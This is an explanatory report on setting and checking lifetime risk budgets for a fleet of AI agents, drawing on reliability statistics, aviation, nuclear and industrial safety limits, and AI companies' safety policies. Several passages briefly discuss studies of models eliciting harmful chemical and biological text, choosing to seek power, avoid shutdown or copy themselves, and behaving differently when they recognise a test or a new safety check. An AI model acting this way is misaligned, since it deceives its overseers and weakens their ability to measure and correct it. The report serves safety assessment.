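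*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) called reliability requirements of this kind *ultra-high*. A system can fall short of them and still pass every practical test. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation, equivalent to the 3/n rule, that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse.

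Three clean years from the fleet would still be evidence. An observer who first thought every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would, after n clean steps, put the chance of another n clean steps at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. To be much more confident than that, the observer would need some reason besides the clean record to think that the system may be unable to fail.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

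Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of one type. Flight tests cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate. For software, Western regulators ask developers to follow a standard, DO-178C, rather than demonstrate the rate statistically. The standard lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the lowest class that has any. These objectives concern requirements, code and checks on both, and none of them measures a failure rate.

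Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an explanation of how such work could support a claim about decades of flying. It gives assessors confidence that the software has no *faults*, meaning flaws that could cause a catastrophic failure. Let P be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q its failure probability per flight if it is not. The chance of n flights without a failure is then

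P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n

which is the mixture formula with two possible failure rates. As in the example of the suspected flaw, the result never drops below P, so a P of 99% would be enough for the fleet's 1% budget.

Few people would accept P alone. As Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out, being 90% sure that an aircraft has no catastrophic software fault is little comfort if the other 10% means a crash on one flight in a hundred. Past operation can limit that danger. After n clean steps, Bayes' rule puts the chance of m more at

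[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, and experts have little basis for guessing it. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people tend to judge probabilities well only where they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. So they use the q that gives the lowest chance of m more clean steps, and prove that no other distribution of possible failure rates with the same P gives a lower chance. This method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) sets out its general form, in which the assessor applies Bayes' rule to every prior that fits the evidence and reports the worst result.

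The worst q is an intermediate one, because a system with a very high q would already have failed and one with a very low q probably won't fail in the next m steps. Assuming a high q to be safe therefore makes the estimate too optimistic. For example, if a faulty system fails at every step, a single step without failure proves that the system is fault-free.

Given one clean year, a prior P of 50% guarantees a chance above 80% of another clean year, and a P of 90% guarantees more than 95%. For the thousand agents, solving the same formula for a 1% risk over the next three years gives:

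| Prior probability of no fault | Clean operation needed first, by a fleet of the same size |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82 years |
| 90% | 10 years |
| 95% | 4 years |
| 99% | none |

Ten years is far less than 900, but still too long to wait before a three-year deployment. Rushby and colleagues suggest that aviation avoids such a wait by expanding in stages. Flight tests and assurance need only justify flying a few aircraft for the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support flying a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. Bishop and colleagues developed this into a method for deciding how fast to expand a fleet. They calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation that keeps the risk of a mishap below a chosen level. The horizon grows with every failure-free mile, but a larger fleet reaches it sooner.

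Each of these horizons limits the risk of the next stage only. With a 90% prior that there is no fault, a clean record supports a further 29% of its own length at a 1% risk. An operator who starts with a million clean test actions and expands to the horizon each time would reach the full three-year total after 37 stages. Each stage has at most a 1% risk if the earlier ones were clean, but the chance of a failure across all 37 can be nearly 10%, because the prior left a 10% chance of a fault.

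The result therefore depends heavily on where P comes from. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two kinds of evidence for it. The same organisation may have built a series of similar products by the same process, all of which proved free of faults. Or the developer may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch and roughly how many there were to begin with, and can use these to estimate the chance that none remain. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, use the first kind, taken from the operating records of earlier systems.

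But we can know only that the earlier products ran for a long time without failing, not that they were fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace a failure rate of exactly zero with one very close to zero. That works well for systems that face thousands of demands in a lifetime. For the agents, even a rate of 10^-12 would exceed the 1% budget, and by the 3/n rule, an earlier product's record would have to cover trillions of steps to show that its rate was lower.

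Assessors of AI systems also lack much of the evidence they would have for conventional software. Bishop and colleagues observe that machine learning undermines the established methods for checking that software meets its requirements. A high P is easier to justify for a small conventional program that blocks harmful actions than for the model that proposes them.

The chance that an argument for a low failure probability is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. In a 2025 workshop talk, Strigini considered a hypothetical argument that a mission fails with probability 10^-7. If the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the failure probability would be 10^-2 in that case, the overall failure probability is about 10^-3, or 10,000 times the claimed value.

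If test runs might be dependent on one another, an assessor's conservative confidence in a system can eventually fall as successful runs accumulate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows this for an assessor who has only weak evidence of other kinds. A long series of successes is then also consistent with a system that is not quite good enough.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

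Counting failures also discards information. A language model may refuse two requests for a poison recipe, although it would comply with one of them once in a hundred tries and with the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can compute the probability of a particular harmful sentence in a single pass, even if they would never see it by sampling. For a single query and sentence, this avoids the 3/n limit. The danger of queries that nobody has tried remains uncertain.

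Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, so a deployment with n queries should meet about one that dangerous. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For a broad class of distributions, the share of queries scoring above a given level falls exponentially at the top of the range. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line against the score. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. In terms of probabilities, this means

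−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−γ)

where the test data determine the constants C and γ.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The tenfold increase in queries reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the elicitation probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

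Jones and colleagues used this curve to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment, the share of queries above a danger threshold, and the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. Aggregate risk is the closest of the three to a lifetime failure probability, and its formula is the compounding formula with a separate probability for each query. It can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

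For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger samples. A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers also tested a simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten.

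| Forecast | Top-ten method | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.3 powers of ten is a factor of 20, so a forecast risk of 0.1% could easily turn out to be 2%. But forecasts of the highest elicitation probability for harmful answers were too low in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would lead a developer to release a model that isn't safe enough.

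Most of the misuse forecasts were for one specific harmful sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked whether they contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

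The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations. Going from 1,000 queries to the fleet's 1.1 × 10^10 actions would mean extrapolating by a factor of ten million from ten data points. The fitted curve also approaches a probability of one as n grows, so the method assumes that a dangerous enough query exists. That assumption is reasonable for getting text out of a model, but wrong for an action that a permission system makes impossible. The forecasts are better suited to finding risks that a small test would miss than to showing that a risk is below one in a trillion.

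### Testing a dangerous task in pieces

Some harms require several steps that an agent rarely gets right, and testers can examine each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the October 2026 paper on agents that must pass k milestones in order, turns such tests into certificates. Testers set up the situation at the start of each milestone, run the agent from there several times, and record whether it ever passes. A *clean sheet* is a record with no passes.

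The risk over B attempts is approximately Bp^k if each failure erases all progress and (Bp)^k/k! if the agent keeps its progress. Both approximations come from counting where the successes can fall. If progress is lost, the agent needs k successes in a row. This run can end at any of B − k + 1 attempts and has probability p^k each time, so the union bound gives (B − k + 1)p^k, or about Bp^k. If progress is kept, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, each with probability p^k, which gives (Bp)^k/k!.

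*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* applies this to a published evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten tests at each of four milestones. After ten failures, the success rate at a single milestone could still be as high as 31%, at 97.5% confidence. But 40 failures in 40 tests would be too unlikely if all four rates were that high. At the same confidence level, the product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, at about 8.8% each, so the probability of passing all four milestones in a row is at most about 1 in 17,000.

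An attempt is one try at one milestone, not at the whole task. If failures erase all progress, the union bound shows that the risk of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

The gap widens with scale. If every action of the thousand agents were an attempt at such a four-milestone task, certifying a 1% risk over three years would take about 3,800 clean tests when failures erase all progress, and about 58 billion when they don't. A few thousand tests could therefore cover 11 billion attempts, which would be impossible for a single-step harm under the 3/n rule. But this holds only if a failed attempt leaves nothing behind that helps the next one, such as a saved file, a working account or a note in the agent's memory.

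These certificates bound the chance that the agent completes a particular dangerous task by a particular route. They do not cover an agent that deletes a database on its first action, because it has passed no milestones. The model also excludes skipped milestones and alternative routes to the same goal.

Applying the test results to deployment also requires assuming, without a check from the tests, that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in deployment, after any history, is no higher than its chance from the prepared starting state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives a counterexample in which a single cause affects every milestone. Suppose that in one deployment out of a thousand something makes every attempt succeed, while in the others every attempt fails. Tests in fresh deployments would show a success rate of one in a thousand at each milestone. Multiplying these rates for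 a two-milestone task gives an estimated risk of one in a million, but the true risk is one in a thousand. The paper also cites findings by other researchers that estimates from milestones can be too low compared with runs of the whole task.

### From the test to the deployment

The 3/n rule assumes that deployment presents the same mix of situations as the tests. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption and leave open what happens if it fails. They note that adversaries may change their queries to suit the model and that people may put more capable models to new uses.

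A claim that software has no faults is less sensitive to how often each input occurs, because software that cannot fail on any input in a given range is safe whatever mix of those inputs it receives. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage, since the claim carries over to any new use with the same range of inputs and the same requirements. An agent that reads the open web, however, does not have a fixed range of inputs.

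Evidence from old conditions can still raise confidence in a system under new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting its assessors have reason to think is less hazardous. They begin with 80% confidence that the vehicle meets its target, and 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting raise their conservative confidence to 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to 90%, but more of them would barely help. The limit depends on the assessors' prior confidence and on how sure they are about the relation between the two settings.

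After updating a model, developers cannot simply use their beliefs about the old version's failure rate as a prior for the new one, even if they are certain that the new version is safer. Those beliefs may give too much weight to high failure rates. A short record without failures quickly rules out those rates, so the prediction for the new version can be too optimistic.

Logs from the old version carry over in part. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays each logged run under a proposed change, such as a new model or a stricter safety check. If the changed system would have acted as before throughout, the old outcome still stands. If it would have acted differently and carried on, the log does not show what would have happened next, and the operator needs similar logged cases, new runs or a worst-case limit. The method also assumes that nothing else has changed and that the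 agent doesn't know about the change in advance, because an agent that learns of a new safety check may behave differently before the check intervenes.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it always recognises tests and never causes harm in them, a clean record is equally likely whatever its failure rate in deployment, so even a trillion clean tests would not change the estimate. If it mistakes one test in a thousand for real use, a billion clean tests count as only a million, and the 3/n upper limit on its failure rate is a thousand times higher than it appears. Zhao and colleagues therefore hold that test results carry over to deployment only for signs of oversight that were also present in testing.

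## Setting a risk budget for the whole deployment

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on the lifetime risk budget. To set a budget of "a 1% chance of irreversible harm", the people responsible must also decide which events count as harm, how many agents the 1% covers and for how long, and who has the authority to accept that risk. Depending on these choices, the same 1% can permit failure rates per action that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

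### Which events count

Two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a high threshold for harm. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both require AI companies to mitigate risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The operator of the thousand agents might set a much lower threshold, such as the permanent loss of one customer's records. Agents can cause small harms in many more ways than large ones, so a 1% budget that includes small harms is harder to meet.

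Separate budgets for separate harms also need adding up. An operator who allows 1% each for data loss, fraud and physical damage accepts up to 3% in all. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a threshold should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios. The American space-launch industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), but later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the sum of the earlier three.

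A harm can become irreversible if nobody notices it in time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines the chance of recovery as the probability of detecting a harm in time, multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. If an operator notices 90% of wrongful deletions before the backups expire and can restore 95% of those, about one wrongful deletion in seven is permanent. An attacker who suppresses the logs would increase that share, possibly in the highest-stakes cases.

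For failures that people can undo, the natural budget is a limit on their number or rate, because each one takes staff time or money to fix. If the operator's staff can restore 20 records a day, they can keep up with ten wrongful deletions a day for as long as the agents run. The chance of at least one such deletion is close to 100%, but the operator doesn't need that figure to set the budget. If nobody can undo a failure and even one would be unacceptable, the budget should limit the probability that it ever happens.

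The two kinds of budget can lead to different decisions. In the earlier comparison, random failures and a 1% chance of a shared flaw gave the same expected number of failures, so a limit on the expected count would allow both or neither. Only the possible flaw fits within a 1% lifetime budget. But a lifetime budget doesn't account for how many failures follow the first, so if the harm grows with every failure, the operator also needs a limit on expected damage.

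### How much exposure, and for how long

*Exposure* is the amount of activity that a budget covers. The table shows how exposure changes the failure rate that a 1% budget permits over three years.

| What the 1% covers | Actions in three years | Permitted failure rate per action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.1 × 10^7 | 9.1 × 10^-10 |
| 1,000 agents | 1.1 × 10^10 | 9.1 × 10^-13 |
| 1,000 agents, doubling at the start of each later year | 2.6 × 10^10 | 3.9 × 10^-13 |

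If each of the thousand agents has its own 1% budget, uses all of it and fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 99.996%. Growth adds less risk in this example but is easier to overlook. The growing fleet runs 1,000 agents in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third, so by the end of the second year it has completed as many actions as the original fleet would in three. An operator who kept the limit for the original fleet would accept a 2.3% risk over the three years.

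A limit can also apply per hour instead of per action. The thousand agents run for a total of 26 million agent-hours over three years, so the 1% budget allows 3.8 × 10^-10 failures per agent-hour. The two limits are equivalent only while the agents work at the same speed. If a new model takes ten times as many actions an hour at the same risk per action, it still meets the per-action limit, but the lifetime risk rises from 1% to almost 10%.

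The best unit for a risk budget is the one that most closely tracks the risk. Aviation accident statistics may count flights, departures or flight hours, and the International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because time exposed to risk relates best to people's lives. For an agent whose failures come from unfamiliar inputs, the number of new situations may be a better measure than hours. For misuse by criminals, Anterola and colleagues count the expected number of attack attempts per year. They then multiply the resulting harm by a factor that depends on how widely available the model is. The factor is one for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model anyone can download and modify.

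The risk per action may also differ between long and short runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Limited internal use revealed failures that earlier evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* claims that doubling the number of steps between reviews more than doubles the risk of a harmful action when the hazard per step is small. But if that hazard is constant, the risk slightly less than doubles. The risk could more than double if the hazard rises during the run, but whether it rises needs to be measured.

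Choosing the period means deciding when the covered actions take place and how long afterwards a resulting harm still counts. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months for AI because it fits the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside the threshold. A budget for the thousand agents could cover three years of actions and count any irreversible harm from them, however late it appears.

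A yearly risk limit resets each year, but the chance of causing harm at least once keeps growing over the deployment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that somebody damages critical infrastructure with a language model's help. If the risk were 10% every year and the years were independent, the chance of such damage occurring at least once in seven years would be about 52%.

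### Who accepts the figure

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose an acceptable level of risk in three main ways. They copy limits from other industries, weigh costs against benefits, or look at risks that people already accept, such as driving. Most seem to copy, and many have ended up with the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

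Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under such a scheme, the 1% would be the higher limit, and an operator who could cheaply reduce the risk to 0.1% would have to do so.

In aviation, the regulator sets the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that for high-risk AI, too, neither engineers nor companies that certify themselves can decide the acceptable failure rate, and that no major jurisdiction has yet publicly decided it. The operator of the thousand agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. It earns the revenue while its customers may bear the irreversible harm, so its willingness to accept a 1% risk doesn't show that its customers would accept it.

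Limits on individual companies also don't limit the total risk to the public. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In this scenario, the caps reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though these figures are illustrative judgments. A regulator who sets such caps would still have to add up the remaining risks across companies.

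### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The best-known numerical safety limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance on certifying large airplanes, traces the figure to Concorde.

In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of these resulted from the airplane's systems, which gave those systems a limit of one per 10 million flight hours, or 10^-7 per hour. Checking every hazard against a combined limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had at most 100 system-related *catastrophic failure conditions*, which would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. Dividing 10^-7 equally among 100 conditions gave each a limit of 10^-9 per flight hour.

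The FAA requires catastrophic failures to be *extremely improbable*, which it defines as not expected to occur during the life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers calculate the average probability per flight hour by dividing the number of times they predict a failure condition will occur over that life by the total hours flown.

If all airplanes of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a condition with a rate of 10^-9 per hour has an expected count of 0.1, or about a 10% chance of ever occurring. Together, 100 such conditions have an expected count of ten, so an airplane type could meet the limit for every condition and still be very likely to suffer a catastrophe. The FAA says these limits are not its goals or expectations for accident rates, and that it has kept them because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable.

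The budget for the thousand agents is stricter than aviation's. Its limit of 3.8 × 10^-10 per hour covers every kind of irreversible harm, so the comparable aviation figure is the 10^-7 per hour for all of an airplane's systems together, about 260 times higher.

Under aviation's design rules, there is also a requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The FAA treats several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent. By that standard, copies of the same model that check each other's actions would not count as separate safeguards. For hidden faults, one accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below one in a thousand. If an agent's permission system could break unnoticed once in 10,000 hours, the operator would have to test it at least every ten hours.

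The FAA's numerical limits do not cover the failures that matter most for AI agents. Deleting the wrong database is more like a design mistake or a pilot's bad decision than the failure of a worn part. The FAA applies the limits to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and it does not count mistakes in requirements or design as failures. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and asks for disciplined development instead, which for software means following standards such as DO-178C. It also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews and maintenance staff.

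### Reactors and industrial machines

Nuclear regulators set risk limits per year of operation. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits on the risk of death to a member of the public, under which a risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have used a similar goal of severe core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants and less than once in 100,000 at new ones.

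The world has roughly 400 power reactors. One that just meets the goal for existing plants has a 0.6% chance of severe core damage in 60 years. If all 400 just met it, there would be such an accident about every 25 years on average, and the chance of at least one in 60 years would be 91% if accidents were independent. That assumption can fail badly, as it did at Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. A limit per reactor suits a person who lives near one plant, because their risk hardly changes when another country builds more, but it is not enough for a government or an industry that wants no such accident anywhere.

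Nuclear engineers estimate these frequencies by listing sequences of events that could damage the core and combining the failure rates of the pumps, valves and power supplies involved. They have long failure records for many of these parts. Nobody has a comparable list of accident sequences for an agent that can read the open web, or failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

Industrial safety uses hourly rates. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions, such as stopping a press when someone opens its guard. It defines four *safety integrity levels*, with these limits for functions that operate often or continuously:

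| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Even level 4, the highest, is not strict enough for the thousand agents. If each agent had its own level 4 permission system, and every dangerous failure let an irreversible harm through, the lifetime risk would be between 2.6% and 23%. The hourly rates also describe random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate from records of many identical parts. For design faults, including all software faults, the standard prescribes stricter development methods at each higher level instead of a measured rate. An operator could use these methods to build a permission system, but they help little with a model that learns its behaviour through training.

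### What AI proposals and policies state

Most AI developers' policies limit what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, while a *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies that aim to keep risk at an "acceptable level". Anterola and colleagues report that nine of the twelve have capability thresholds, and they quote three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks.

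Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks don't specify a probability, an amount of use or a time period. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, and its "Critical" level includes finding and developing previously unknown exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category from its policy in February 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with Google DeepMind's wording 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and called its references to "acceptable" risk vague and discretionary.

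OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework* extends its risk assessments to some internal uses of models, which widens the exposure they cover. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (September 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation.

A capability threshold is the same whether ten trusted testers use a model for a week or millions of people use it. Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds but derive them from risk thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. Modeling the harm requires estimating how many people will use the model and how many of them are malicious.

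Other proposals come closer to a lifetime budget. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, caps the total probability of exceeding any of three risk limits over a fixed number of future steps. The table compares these proposals with the companies' cyber thresholds.

| Proposal or policy | Limit | Exposure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Probability and severity of harm, no figure | Worldwide | 12 months |
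| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | 10%, as an example | One language model, amount of use not stated | One year |
| *CENTRY* | A total probability, no figure | Steps under one policy | A fixed number of steps |
| Anterola and colleagues | Expected harm | Attack attempts, adjusted for access | One year |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "Severe" expected harm | None | None |
| OpenAI, cyber | Capability | None | None |

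CENTRY's limit applies only to the next stretch of steps, so a system that keeps renewing the guarantee accumulates risk with each renewal. Almost any risk can look small over a short enough stretch. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) calculates the probability that an agent reaches a catastrophic state within a set time. In its warehouse-robot example, one component of the risk is tiny because that time is less than a second. The paper uses its scores to compare designs, not to estimate actual losses.

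A *safety case* could contain a complete risk budget. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context could be 1,000 agents running for three years, and "acceptably safe" could mean a 1% lifetime risk. But a developer could also describe the context only as customer support, without the number of agents or the period, and still satisfy the definition.

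Some developers compare a new model's risk with that of an earlier model or a competitor's. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that the total risk can rise unnoticed when these baselines shift. If each of 20 releases adds half a percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, every release stays within a one-point limit on added risk, but the total rises by ten points.

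### Are the numbers only guesses?

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand little about why AI systems fail. A company that needs a low estimate can exploit this uncertainty to produce one, and the number will make the company look more rigorous than it is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that relying only on probabilities may distract from dangers that nobody can meaningfully quantify.

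The uncertainty is large even for harms that already happen every day. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe the success probabilities and attack volumes in their model as illustrative assumptions.

This objection applies more to estimates of risk than to the budget. The 1% is a decision about how much risk to accept rather than a measurement, so it can be exact. False precision becomes a problem when somebody claims that a particular fleet meets the budget.

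A company that leaves out the lifetime figure is still guessing at it. Suppose it approves the thousand agents on evidence that fewer than one action in a million causes irreversible harm. Over three years, that evidence is compatible with nearly 11,000 such harms. Anyone who considers the approval reasonable must believe that the true rate is far lower, that the harms are tolerable, or that the agents will run for only a minute or two. Each is a guess about the lifetime risk that nobody can challenge because it isn't written down. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that a company implicitly accepts some level of risk whenever it deploys a model, even if it has set no risk thresholds.

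Aviation's limit was also based on rough assumptions, the 10% share of accidents and the 100 failure conditions, but decades of flying have given regulators a way to check whether the resulting rules work. Experience is much less useful for checking a budget for a harm that must never happen, because the record looks the same under a good budget and a bad one until the first failure.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the stricter view that any catastrophic failure rate above zero should be presumed unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. This is a sensible burden of proof, but it would not work as a budget. No finite test can show that a failure rate is zero, so a budget of zero would rule out every system that lacks a proof, and even a proof depends on assumptions that might be wrong.

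For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They also want companies to set the thresholds before estimating the risk, so that nobody can look at an estimate and then declare it acceptable. Even with poor estimates, a budget set in advance lets an operator reject evidence that falls far short of what the budget requires, such as a bound of one in a million for the thousand agents.

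## Dividing the budget over time

The simplest way to turn a lifetime budget into a limit on today's risk is to give every step an equal share. With a budget of δ and n steps, each step may fail with probability at most δ/n, so the total failure probability is at most δ by the union bound. For the thousand agents, a lifetime budget of 1% allows 9 × 10^-13 per action, or 9.1 × 10^-6 per day over 1,095 days.

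Dividing the budget equally by day is the same as dividing it equally by action only while the workload stays constant. If the fleet doubles at the start of the second year and again at the start of the third, equal daily shares require each action in the third year to have a quarter of the failure probability allowed in the first.

### Why equal shares become so strict

Control engineers face the same problem with vehicles and robots that must avoid obstacles despite random disturbances. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish two ways to limit the risk. A *stage-wise* constraint limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each time step. A *mission-wide* constraint sets a minimum for the probability of staying safe from the first step to the last, called the *mission-wide probability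 of safety*.

Suppose this probability must be at least S over N steps, but the controller can only enforce some safety level s at each step. Each step then carries a risk of up to 1 − s, so the union bound guarantees a mission-wide probability of at least 1 − N(1 − s). Setting this to be at least S and solving for s gives

s ≥ (N − 1)/N + S/N

For S = 99%, each step must be 99.9% safe if there are 10 steps, and 99.999% safe if there are 1,000. Even someone who would accept a 50% chance of failure over 1,000 steps would need each step to be 99.95% safe.

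On a long mission, the limit is therefore almost a hard constraint, a rule that the system must never break. Wang and Gros point out that hard constraints make a controller very cautious, and that no controller can satisfy them if the disturbances are unbounded. Under such a rule, the only action open to an agent might be to do nothing.

Some of this strictness is unavoidable, because even if failures are independent, a small budget allows hardly more risk per step than the union bound does. But the union bound wastes budget when violations cluster. The per-step risks add up to the expected number of unsafe steps, which equals the chance of at least one unsafe step multiplied by the average number in missions that have any. If a vehicle that leaves its lane stays out for ten steps on average, the sum is ten times the chance of ever leaving the lane. A controller that keeps the sum below 1%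 therefore keeps the real risk below 0.1%, and may drive much more slowly than necessary. Wang and Gros note that more refined inequalities, which account for how often successive steps are unsafe together, can recover some of the wasted budget.

For an irreversible failure, the operator can avoid this double counting by counting only the first failure. A first failure on day 5 rules out a first failure on day 9, so the probabilities of a first failure on each day add up exactly to the lifetime failure probability. Equal shares can still waste some of the budget, because some days or actions need less risk than others.

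### Moving risk to where it helps most

In 2008 Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed *iterative risk allocation*, which starts from equal shares and improves them in rounds:

1. Find the best plan in which no step exceeds its share of the risk.
2. Calculate how much risk the plan takes at each step. Where a step takes less than its share, its constraint is *slack*.
3. Take unused risk from those steps and divide it equally among the steps that use their whole share.
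4. Find the best plan under the new shares, and repeat until the improvement is negligible.

The total never rises above the budget. The plan also never gets worse, because the previous plan still satisfies the new shares.

Suppose an agent moves a company's records to a new server by copying them, redirecting other programs to the copies and deleting the originals. The company accepts a 0.9% risk of permanently losing records, so it initially allots 0.3% to each of the three steps. Copying carries a 0.2% risk without human review. For the other two steps, doubling the hours of review halves the risk. Redirecting needs 4 hours of review to reach 0.3%, and deleting needs 25.

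| Allocation | Copying | Redirecting | Deleting | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 29 |
| After moving the unused risk | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 24.9 |
| Best possible | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 21 |

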